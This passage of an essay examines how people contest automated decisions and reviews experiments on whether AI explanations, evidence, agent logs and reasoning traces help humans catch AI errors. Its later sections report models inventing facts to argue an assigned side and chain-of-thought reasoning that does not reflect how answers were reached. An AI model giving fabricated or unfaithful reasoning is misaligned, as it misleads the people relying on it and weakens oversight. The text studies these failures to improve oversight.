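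Intuition helps less when a pattern is merely strange. Selbst and Barocas ask what a doctor should make of a model that links pneumonia deaths to skin cancer. The link could be an accident of the data or a real discovery, and the doctor can't tell which by common sense. People can also accept an intuitive explanation too easily. LIME revealed that an image classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which seems like an obvious mistake for a classifier to make. While writing about it, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up. They concluded that the explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

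They also think counterfactuals mostly help people adapt to a system's rules, and are less helpful for questioning whether those rules are justified. They point out that Wachter and colleagues' only example of contesting a decision depends on the data being inaccurate or missing.

Huang and Grote find a stronger use in discrimination cases. If a rejected job applicant learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, their complaint is about what the decision depended on, so the accuracy of the model's prediction doesn't matter. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument about nearby errors doesn't apply here, and they deliberately leave ethical grounds like this aside.

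Even then, one counterfactual may not be enough. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a lawsuit over personality tests. He would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his illness caused the low result and had little bearing on the job. Other applicants may have to test several characteristics together, because a model could reject a woman of colour whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a man of colour, but accepted as a white man. Ten characteristics can be varied in 1,023 combinations.

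Huang and Grote's other useful case is Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and iron deficiency causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual doesn't refute the prediction, but if he knows enough medicine, it can help him see that his thalassaemia might. Similarly, if the housing claimant were told that irregular earnings raised the fraud score, they would know to ask their employer for a letter about shift patterns.

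### Disagreement among equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. One comes from how developers build models. Some of their choices reflect knowledge of the subject, but others are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start training. Developers who repeat the process with different choices get a collection of models, known as a Rashomon set, that perform about equally well overall but can disagree about individuals. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity.

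Suppose a lender trains 20 such models, and 7 approve an applicant while 13 refuse. If the applicant's facts warrant refusal, 7 of the models are wrong. If they warrant approval, 13 are wrong. Either way, at least 7 out of 20 are wrong about this applicant:

estimated lower bound on the chance of error = min(7/20, 13/20) = 0.35

The bound assumes that the recorded facts are true, that the model the lender used is in effect a random draw from the same process as the other 20, and that the lender has no good reason to think it is better than the others. The lender must also draw the 20 at random, without picking ones that happen to agree.

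The 0.35 is the chance that a model drawn in this way gets this applicant wrong, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. All 13 refusing models, including the lender's, are right if the facts warrant refusal and wrong if they warrant approval. We can't tell from the vote which is true, but it suggests that the lender's process would have approved the same applicant about a third of the time. That seems a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to approve the loan.

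Twenty models are also a small sample, so the true share that would approve could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. The estimate also tends to be too low. If the process produced approvals and refusals equally often, samples of 20 would give an average estimate of 0.41 instead of 0.50. If all 20 models refuse, the bound is zero, but the refusal could still be wrong because the models were all trained on the same data and may share the same mistake.

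Models can split over an applicant in two ways. They may all put the applicant close to the threshold, some at 69% and some at 71%. Or their estimates may range from 40% to 95%, which would mean that the data provides little basis for predictions about people like this applicant. If the lender reported the individual estimates, the applicant could see which kind of split had occurred. The line "7 of 20 comparable models would have approved you" takes seconds to read, but the applicant has to trust that the lender chose the models fairly.

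### Correcting the record and running the model again

Freiesleben and colleagues call wrong inputs, like the housing claimant's income of 2,150, "wrong feature values". To show that a false fact changed the decision, the claimant needs to prove the true value and find out what the model outputs when given it. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose letting people see the data about them and make a limited number of what-if queries.

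Suppose the claimant proves that their income was 1,750, and when the fraud model uses that figure, its score falls from 0.73 to 0.64. The agency investigates only claims that score above 0.70, so by its own rule it shouldn't have flagged this one. If the score fell only to 0.71, the flag would stand. The claimant's argument depends on the model being correct when it has the right facts. The agency could deny that it is, but it would then have trouble defending any of the model's scores.

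This query and a counterfactual explanation both describe what a model does with altered inputs. The query is better evidence because it changes the input to its true value, so the result is about the claimant rather than a similar person.

### Facts the system never considered

Facts the decision-maker didn't have can also justify a reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if taking them into account changes the correct decision. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student can produce early drafts, handwritten notes or a document's version history.

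Extra evidence can prevent many errors. Imagine 100 applicants with identical files, of whom 40 would repay. A lender that requires a 50% chance of repayment refuses them all and is wrong about 40. It then learns that 45 of them have signed contracts for permanent jobs, and that 36 of these 45 would repay, compared with 4 of the other 55. It now approves the 45, of whom nine will default, and refuses the 55, of whom four would have repaid, so it is wrong about 13. Its decisions improve on average but not in every case, because it had correctly refused the nine who will default.

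Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the estimates are accurate. The proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, and 144 of 200 applicants with identical files would repay. That is 72%, so the lender approves them all and is wrong about 56. New evidence then divides them into a group of 100 in which 69 would repay and another 100 in which 75 would. The lender refuses the first group and approves the second. It now refuses 69 people who would have repaid and approves 25 who will not, so it is wrong about 94. This can still be sensible for the lender, because a 70% threshold implies that it minds a default more than a lost customer, and the errors weighted that way do fall.

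Overruling evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision is normatively wrong. But for some wrong predictions, no such evidence exists when the decision is made. For example, an applicant whose finances all point to default might win the lottery and repay.

It also puts a heavy burden on the person. The fraud model has no input for an employer's letter, so nobody can rerun it with the letter included. The claimant has to persuade a staff member that the letter lowers the probability of fraud enough to matter, and the two sides may end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues think organisations should be most willing to listen when their model performs poorly or its prediction for the individual is uncertain.

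### Letting people question the system

Stewart proposes a broader right to test a system, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask for access to a test version, submit up to 50 altered inputs and see the score for each, with a confidence interval and a percentile rank. The affected person would choose which facts to vary, a choice the organisation makes in a counterfactual explanation.

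His example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose job application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes one thing at a time:

| Change to the application | Score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 |

She would have grounds for appeal if any change moved her score across the threshold, or shifted it by more than 15 percentile points (more than 5 if she was already close to the threshold). Three or more changes that together fit a known pattern of discrimination would also be grounds. Stewart expects random variation of 2 to 5 points, based on informal testing, and sets the 15-point level above that. He would let regulators adjust the 15-point level.

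In the appeal, the employer would have to justify the differences, and an adjudicator would decide whether the two versions should have scored the same. The change to the graduation year is strong evidence because it suggests the system penalises age. The last change is much weaker evidence, since the employer could fairly answer that the technologies are different and Maria may not know the newer ones.

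People also have to think of the right questions. Huang and Grote propose a similar system with a limited number of queries, and would add case workers who know the law, the statistics and earlier cases. A case worker who heard about Behm's medical history could have suggested testing the effect of his personality score. Stewart would have regulators design standard sets of tests for characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, which would use 10 to 15 queries. The person would only need to request the tests and read a plain-language report.

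### Gaming, copying, privacy and cost

One objection is that people could use the queries to learn what to write on their next application. Stewart replies that testers in the United States have submitted matched applications to check for fair housing since 1968, without the gaming that critics predicted. He also argues that 50 queries are too few to map a complicated system. They are, however, more than enough to find a single cut-off. If there are 1,000 possible income figures, someone can find the one at which a refusal becomes an approval in about ten queries, by halving the range each time. A limit on queries therefore does little to stop people lying about one number, and the lender would still need to check payslips.

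The limit also gives uneven protection against copying. Stewart estimates that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system. That may be enough to protect a complicated model, but some lenders use scorecards that just add up points. A scorecard with 40 numerical inputs has 41 unknowns, one weight for each input and a constant, and anyone who gets exact scores for 41 well-chosen queries can work them out. The lender could round the scores or return only "approve" or "refuse", but honest applicants would then learn less from their tests. Groups might also pool their queries, so Stewart proposes that organisations look for many applicants submitting the same sequence of queries.

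Huang and Grote also warn that answers could reveal sensitive information about other people. Methods to prevent such leaks work only if the number of queries is limited, and each query removed makes it less likely that someone will find the evidence they need. Huang and Grote suggest balancing privacy against access to evidence according to what is at stake in the decision.

Stewart accepts that direct access is a bad idea for fraud detection, where some users would be trying to avoid getting caught. Licensed representatives would test those systems on people's behalf and face professional penalties for misusing what they learned. The housing claimant couldn't query the fraud model, but a representative could run it with the corrected income and report the new score. That score would be enough for the claimant, who needs only one answer, though someone would first have to train, license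 and pay the representatives.

Organisations could cheat too by making the test version behave better than the live one. Stewart's remedies include surprise audits and penalties for treating test queries differently.

Estimates of the cost are rough. Stewart expects few people to use the right, because US consumers make about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, or one for every 25 people with active credit. He puts the cost of handling each dispute at $5 to $10, which comes to $40 million to $80 million a year. Testing a model might cost more per case, particularly if a case worker or representative is involved. Huang and Grote leave open how much would be too much. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that if an organisation can't afford to support people who contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate those decisions.

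The kinds of evidence also differ in how much work and computing they require. Once staff have checked a correction, running the corrected file through an existing model takes almost no further work. Training 20 models takes roughly 20 times the computing of training one, and each has to meet the same standards of fairness, but the lender can then use the same 20 for every applicant.

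## Experiments comparing AI explanations with raw evidence

Fok and Weld argue that when an AI system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it, an explanation improves the person's decision only if it lets them verify the answer. For this purpose, they think it hardly matters whether the explanation describes how the system reached its answer, so even a justification invented afterwards is useful if the person can check it.

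Two of their examples involve highlighted text. In one, a user asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the system answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, so the user can confirm the answer at a glance. In the other, the system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but the user would have to read all of it to find that out. A housing claimant who learns only that irregular earnings raised their fraud score is in a similar position to the second user.

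To support their argument, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from 25 papers, checking each for complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI system working together do better than either alone. In 5 results, the explanation allowed verification and the team beat both. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification and the team didn't beat both. The other 3 are ambiguous. The team beat both without an explanation that allowed verification, but it also did so when people saw only the system's recommendation and a confidence score.

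In 17 of the 21 failures, the explanations listed or highlighted the factors that counted most, and the tasks included lending, pretrial detention and fraud detection. The five successes, none of which involved a decision about a person, came from trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

Fok and Weld did the classification themselves, already knowing the results, and some of the calls were close. For example, two of the experiments gave people written reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld counted the reasons as verifiable in the experiment where people could question the AI system, and as unverifiable in the other.

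The success of that experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, may also owe less to checking than it appears to. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed its transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On exam questions about factual knowledge, people who got the right answer sent the AI system 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. People did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the system's answers to the rest.

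That strategy can score higher than either the person or the system alone, even if nobody checks the system's answers. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the others, for a score of 55%. If an AI system is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, replacing the guesses with its answers raises the score to 82%. The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since they may also have sent more messages about harder questions. The pattern also did not appear in the other half of the experiment, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time.

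### Making errors cheaper to find

The maze result in Fok and Weld's table comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI answer when the person would have judged better without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured it as the share of wrong AI answers that people accepted. They suspected that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and tested this in five studies with 731 participants.

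Each maze had four exits, only one of which people could reach. A simulated AI system named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the system's path to that exit drawn on the maze. Whenever the system was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to over-reliance. Participants could easily solve a small maze themselves, so the path saved them little effort. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), the path reduced over-reliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same kind of path but were harder to follow, and people who got them accepted wrong exits about as often as people who got no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

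In a small follow-up, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. An organisation couldn't copy this directly, because the researchers knew where each error was, and an organisation that knew would presumably correct it. But software can mark entries that look suspicious. In the housing case, it could highlight two payments of 400 on the same day and prompt the claimant to confirm whether both arrived.

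### Passages against explanations

Written explanations can be wrong without a visible flaw, unlike wrong paths through a maze, which always have one. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, where 80 online workers judged claims about general facts that other people had written to be misleading. The workers were split into five groups of 16, and each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claim. Another also got ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, about 1,900 words in all. A third got a short explanation in which ChatGPT, working from the same paragraphs, argued that the claim was true or false. ChatGPT's verdict was right 78% of the time.

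People who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for people who read the paragraphs and 59% for people who saw only the claim. They took 1.01 minutes per claim, while people who read the paragraphs took 2.53. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the paragraphs and 49% for people who saw only the claim.

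Readers who did reject a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself, so a more consistent one would have given them less reason to doubt it. For example, one true claim said that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

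Giving people both the paragraphs and the explanation didn't solve the problem. When ChatGPT was wrong, this group was right 43% of the time, somewhat less often than the group given the paragraphs alone, although the difference could be chance. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation didn't save them any reading either.

For nearly a fifth of the claims, the paragraphs found by the search lacked at least one sentence that people needed, and accuracy was lower on those claims. The groups were also small. Each had 16 people judging 20 claims each, which gives about 70 judgements per group on claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

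### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini model had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth. They then built an AI fact-checker that works in five steps:

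1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects quotations, which a program checks word for word against the search results.
4. It reasons about each claim, citing the quotations.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The system judged each sentence 50 times and adopted the most common verdict among the attempts that followed the required format. Its confidence score was the share of those attempts that agreed with the verdict. Over all 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online and working without help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

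Jain and colleagues concentrated on those 280 sentences because a human check could add most there. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no AI help and could only do its own research online. Eight groups saw different parts of the system's work, from the search results alone to everything, including the verdict and confidence score. The last group saw a complete case for each answer.

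Raters who saw search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. (The paper gives this baseline as 69.3% in one place, but its separate figures for right and wrong verdicts fit 67.3%.) No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

The quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the system's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, so they did no detectable harm. The system may have found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case raters who saw only the evidence could still reach the right one.

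When the system was right, raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate, at 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the system got wrong. These raters had all read warnings that the verdict could be incorrect.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
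|---|---|---|
| **Si and colleagues** | | |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| **Jain and colleagues, 280 hard sentences** | | |
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit from quotations. The harm was large in both experiments, and Jain and colleagues' result would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% with quotations is less certain (p = 0.023), because they compared nine kinds of help with the baseline, and one of the nine could easily look good by luck. Quotations were also not significantly better than most of the other kinds.

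In proof-system terms, adding a verdict makes the check more complete but less sound, because people accept more right answers and also more wrong ones. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the AI system is right. If the rates in the table held everywhere, people shown verdicts would make more correct judgements than people shown raw evidence once the system was right more than about 70% of the time on Si and colleagues' figures, or 74% on Jain and colleagues'. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so an organisation that cares about average accuracy could reasonably show the verdict. But a claimant whose benefit was wrongly stopped is always in the table's right-hand column, where the system is wrong, so showing the verdict makes people more likely to accept the error, however accurate the system is for others.

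### Arguments for both answers

Another way to keep people from relying on a verdict is to give them an argument for each side. In Si and colleagues' experiment, one group read two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. On claims where the single explanation had been wrong, this group was right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who read only that explanation. On claims where the single explanation had been right, the figures were 73% and 87%. In both cases, the group's accuracy was close to that of people who read the paragraphs.

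Sometimes ChatGPT failed to argue for the side it had been assigned. At other times it invented facts to support that side. For example, when assigned to defend the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it simply stated that he did. When assigned to argue against the claim, it wrote correctly that he ranked fifth. A reader who knew nothing about baseball could only have chosen between the two arguments by their style.

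Jain and colleagues' debate group did worse, at 64.9%. This was significantly below the 73.3% for raters with quotations alone, but not significantly below the 67.3% for raters with no help. The debate caused no over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the system was right, and some raters may have ignored it. Raters in the debate group read twice as much text as those in the next longest condition, and the researchers hadn't trained the system to argue for both sides. Neither side could answer the other, so the experiment provides little evidence about the longer debates that theorists have in mind.

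### Practice, pay and time

The advantage of raw evidence disappeared as Jain and colleagues' raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, those without help were right on 74.1% of judgements about the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

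Practice also complicates one of the paper's headline results. Jain and colleagues had the AI system judge the sentences it was confident about and used a majority vote of human raters to decide the other 280. The combined judgments were correct 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. But the raters who saw quotations worked later, and some had taken part in earlier rounds. When both groups came from the practised pool, the figures were 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them.

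Most people rarely contest a benefit decision, so they may be more like the raters in the early rounds. A welfare adviser who reads such files every week is closer to the practised raters. The main lesson for the adviser may be to read the file before reading the agency's conclusion.

Paying for accuracy worked less well here than it had with mazes. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on sentences the AI system got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%, but the bonus didn't significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance among those who saw verdicts. One possible reason is that reading web pages carefully may not show a rater which one to believe, whereas tracing a path through a maze carefully enough will reveal the broken wall.

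Every kind of help made raters slower. They took the longest with search results that had no selected quotations, and these did not improve their accuracy, so much of the value seems to come from choosing the right passages. An agency that sent a claimant 300 pages of raw records would be giving them something closer to those search results.

### Whether people read the evidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of adding source links to a language model's answers. The links increased people's reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones, while explanations increased reliance on both. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues report that people clicked on at least one link only 22–28% of the time, and suggest that the links may have worked partly by looking credible. The sources chosen for the experiment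 contained correct information, so a credible appearance was a good guide to accuracy. But if an organisation attached official-looking documents to a wrong decision, people who didn't read them could be misled.

Warren and colleagues showed 208 participants eight factual claims each. The AI system's verdict and certainty appeared on the same screen as the evidence, which was two documents that opened with a click. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, a second got an explanation of what made the system more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the system's verdict or do more research.

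This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. They said they had used the system's explanation, or the restatement of its verdict shown in place of an explanation, in 51.8%. People who trusted the system less tended to use the documents more.

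Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. In the group without them, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. But the explanations didn't make participants significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Across all groups, participants used the system's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues think their explanations may have done less harm than those in earlier studies because they pointed to specific passages, which participants could compare with the documents. Some participants reported catching errors that way.

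Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved anyone's judgement. The task also encouraged people to pay attention to the AI system. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true, and some read the documents and paid little attention to the system. The researchers then asked participants to decide whether to use the system's verdict instead, and added a five-minute limit.

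Participants also wanted the name of each document's source, which the researchers had deliberately removed. Some tried to guess a document's reliability from its style, and several gave more credit to documents with statistics. An exact income figure such as 2,150 could create the same false confidence, which is another reason to name the payer and account beside each payment.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

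Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment had to find evidence themselves, unlike those in the experiments described above, who were given it. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final probabilities. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into.

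GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After up to 16 hours of research each, participants answered 74% correctly without the suggestions and 73% with them, about the same as if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without reading it.

On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answer when they read it, and even more confident after their research. Their confidence rose less than it did for correct answers, so the research was somewhat informative. But many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who couldn't follow the legal material wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

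Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. But it can be reasonable to become more confident after looking for contradictions and finding none. Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research turns up an apparent contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to 82%, and someone who finds one should lower it to 43%. Some people would then reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer, but average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 66%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants misread what they found or gave it too much weight.

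The suggestions from GPT-4 didn't help, and in the first of two waves of participants they were associated with worse results. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A claimant who asks an agency's chatbot how to check the agency's decision might face a similar problem.

This result is consistent with the finding that raw evidence can help. The group that did well in Jain and colleagues' experiment saw selected quotations and no verdict, while Recchia and colleagues' participants all read an answer before they began searching. The questions they faced were also much harder for a layperson. Recchia and colleagues had no group that did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer, so their experiment can't show how much of the problem came from the answer and how much from the difficulty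 of the questions.

Affected people nearly always learn the decision before they check the evidence, because the refusal letter prompts them to check. But an organisation could ask people to confirm the facts before it decides. The housing agency could send the claimant the payment list and household size while the claim is open, without an income total or provisional decision, so that the claimant reads the list without knowing how the agency had interpreted it.

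### Paid raters and affected people

Most participants in these experiments were online workers paid to judge general facts. They had no personal connection to the questions, and a mistake cost them at most a bonus. Someone whose benefit has stopped has far more reason to check carefully. Vasconcelos and colleagues' results suggest that this stronger motivation would reduce over-reliance when the error is visible, but Jain and colleagues' bonus test suggests that it may not be enough when the evidence is hard to judge.

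Claimants also know their own circumstances, so they may spot a false entry in their record much more easily than the raters could spot a false statement about baseball. If so, these experiments understate the value of disclosure. They may overstate it when the error is in a rule or formula, which a claimant knows no better than a rater would. Raters could also search the web for evidence, whereas a claimant can't look up what is in the agency's file.

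Recchia and colleagues' participants began by believing that the AI system was usually right, but a person who has just lost their income may begin by believing that the agency is wrong, and read an ambiguous record as proof of it. That bias would protect them from accepting a bad decision too easily, but it could also lead them to spend weeks appealing a correct one.

The experiments also end once a person has made a judgement, such as marking a sentence "inaccurate". A claimant who finds an error still has to get the decision reversed.

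## Experiments with action logs, stated reasoning and citations

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. Agents usually leave a readable log of those steps so that people can supervise them. A housing agency that used an agent to assess claims could send claimants the log as a plain-language audit trail. The log would help claimants only if they could find errors by reading it.

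### Errors that people missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of action logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. Its log describes each action in words, summarises groups of actions and includes screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in to correct the agent. Leaving aside attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, they and the agent ended with a wrong result in:

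- 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium

The errors were small. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but there were only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

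Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The citation display was a short written account of the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants judged finished answers using these displays and could still open the full log.

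| Display | Correct when the agent was wrong | Correct when the agent was right | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The first column is based on about 23 judgements per display, and each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to luck or easier questions. But the specification may also have done better because its list of assumptions, which participants praised, showed them choices they would otherwise have had to infer from the log. A housing claimant who read "Assumed: one person in the household" would be much more likely to mention the nephew.

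### A faster display that made people surer

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log and highlighted the relevant text and parts of the screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the standard log. Half of the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the usual spread between individual results:

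g = (average with new display − average with standard log) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the standard log. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

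| Outcome | Standard log | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1–7) when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for the difference in time includes zero, so the new display may not have saved time. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small rise in accuracy came entirely from accepting two more right answers with the new one. The rise in confidence is the clearest of the three results, although it is based on only 11 missed errors per display.

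The ticks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers added them by hand, following the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A letter with a tick beside "income verified" would have the same fault if the system that counted the 400 twice also supplied the tick.

### Why reasonable steps misled people

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often gave the agent's method as their reason. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one step badly. For example, the plan "retrieve the payments, add them up and compare the total with the limit" fits both the correct calculation of the claimant's income and the one with the duplicated payment.

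Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time, and its steps look reasonable for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Seeing reasonable steps should raise a reader's confidence that an answer is right only from 75% to 76%. The reader learns much more by checking one figure against its source.

People also find it hard to notice what a record leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI model's moral judgement about an illustrated scenario, along with the model's reasoning. The researchers had altered some of the reasoning. When it contradicted itself, 69% of people reported an error, and when it contained an invented detail, 66% did. When it skipped an important step, only 39% did, compared with 15.5% when the reasoning had nothing wrong with it. People were asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical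 error", and some may not have counted a gap as either. The result is still worrying because gaps were also the most common fault in reasoning that the researchers had not altered. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but did not measurably change how much they said they trusted the system.

### Stated reasoning that did not produce the answer

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reading these traces helps people judge the answers. High-school graduates were given hard science and maths problems with a model's answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, and people who also saw the traces accepted 64.5%. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces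 persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures suggest a milder problem. People who saw the traces accepted about 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for those who didn't, and both groups accepted slightly over half of the wrong ones. This suggests that the traces helped people recognise correct answers but not catch errors, though even that is uncertain with only 25 people per group.

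The reasoning may also be unfaithful, meaning that it may not describe what led the model to its answer. Careful reading can't solve this problem.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning using 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. They asked each of 15 models every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if a model did far better on one version than the other and its errors fitted a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question.

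For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The share of question pairs answered unfaithfully ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Different wording may have led the models to recall different facts, but the researchers also found signs of the leaning toward a particular answer inside the models before they began to reason.

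Each argument about the river looks acceptable by itself, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared. An affected person normally sees one decision and one set of reasons, so they would need a what-if query to find this kind of fault.

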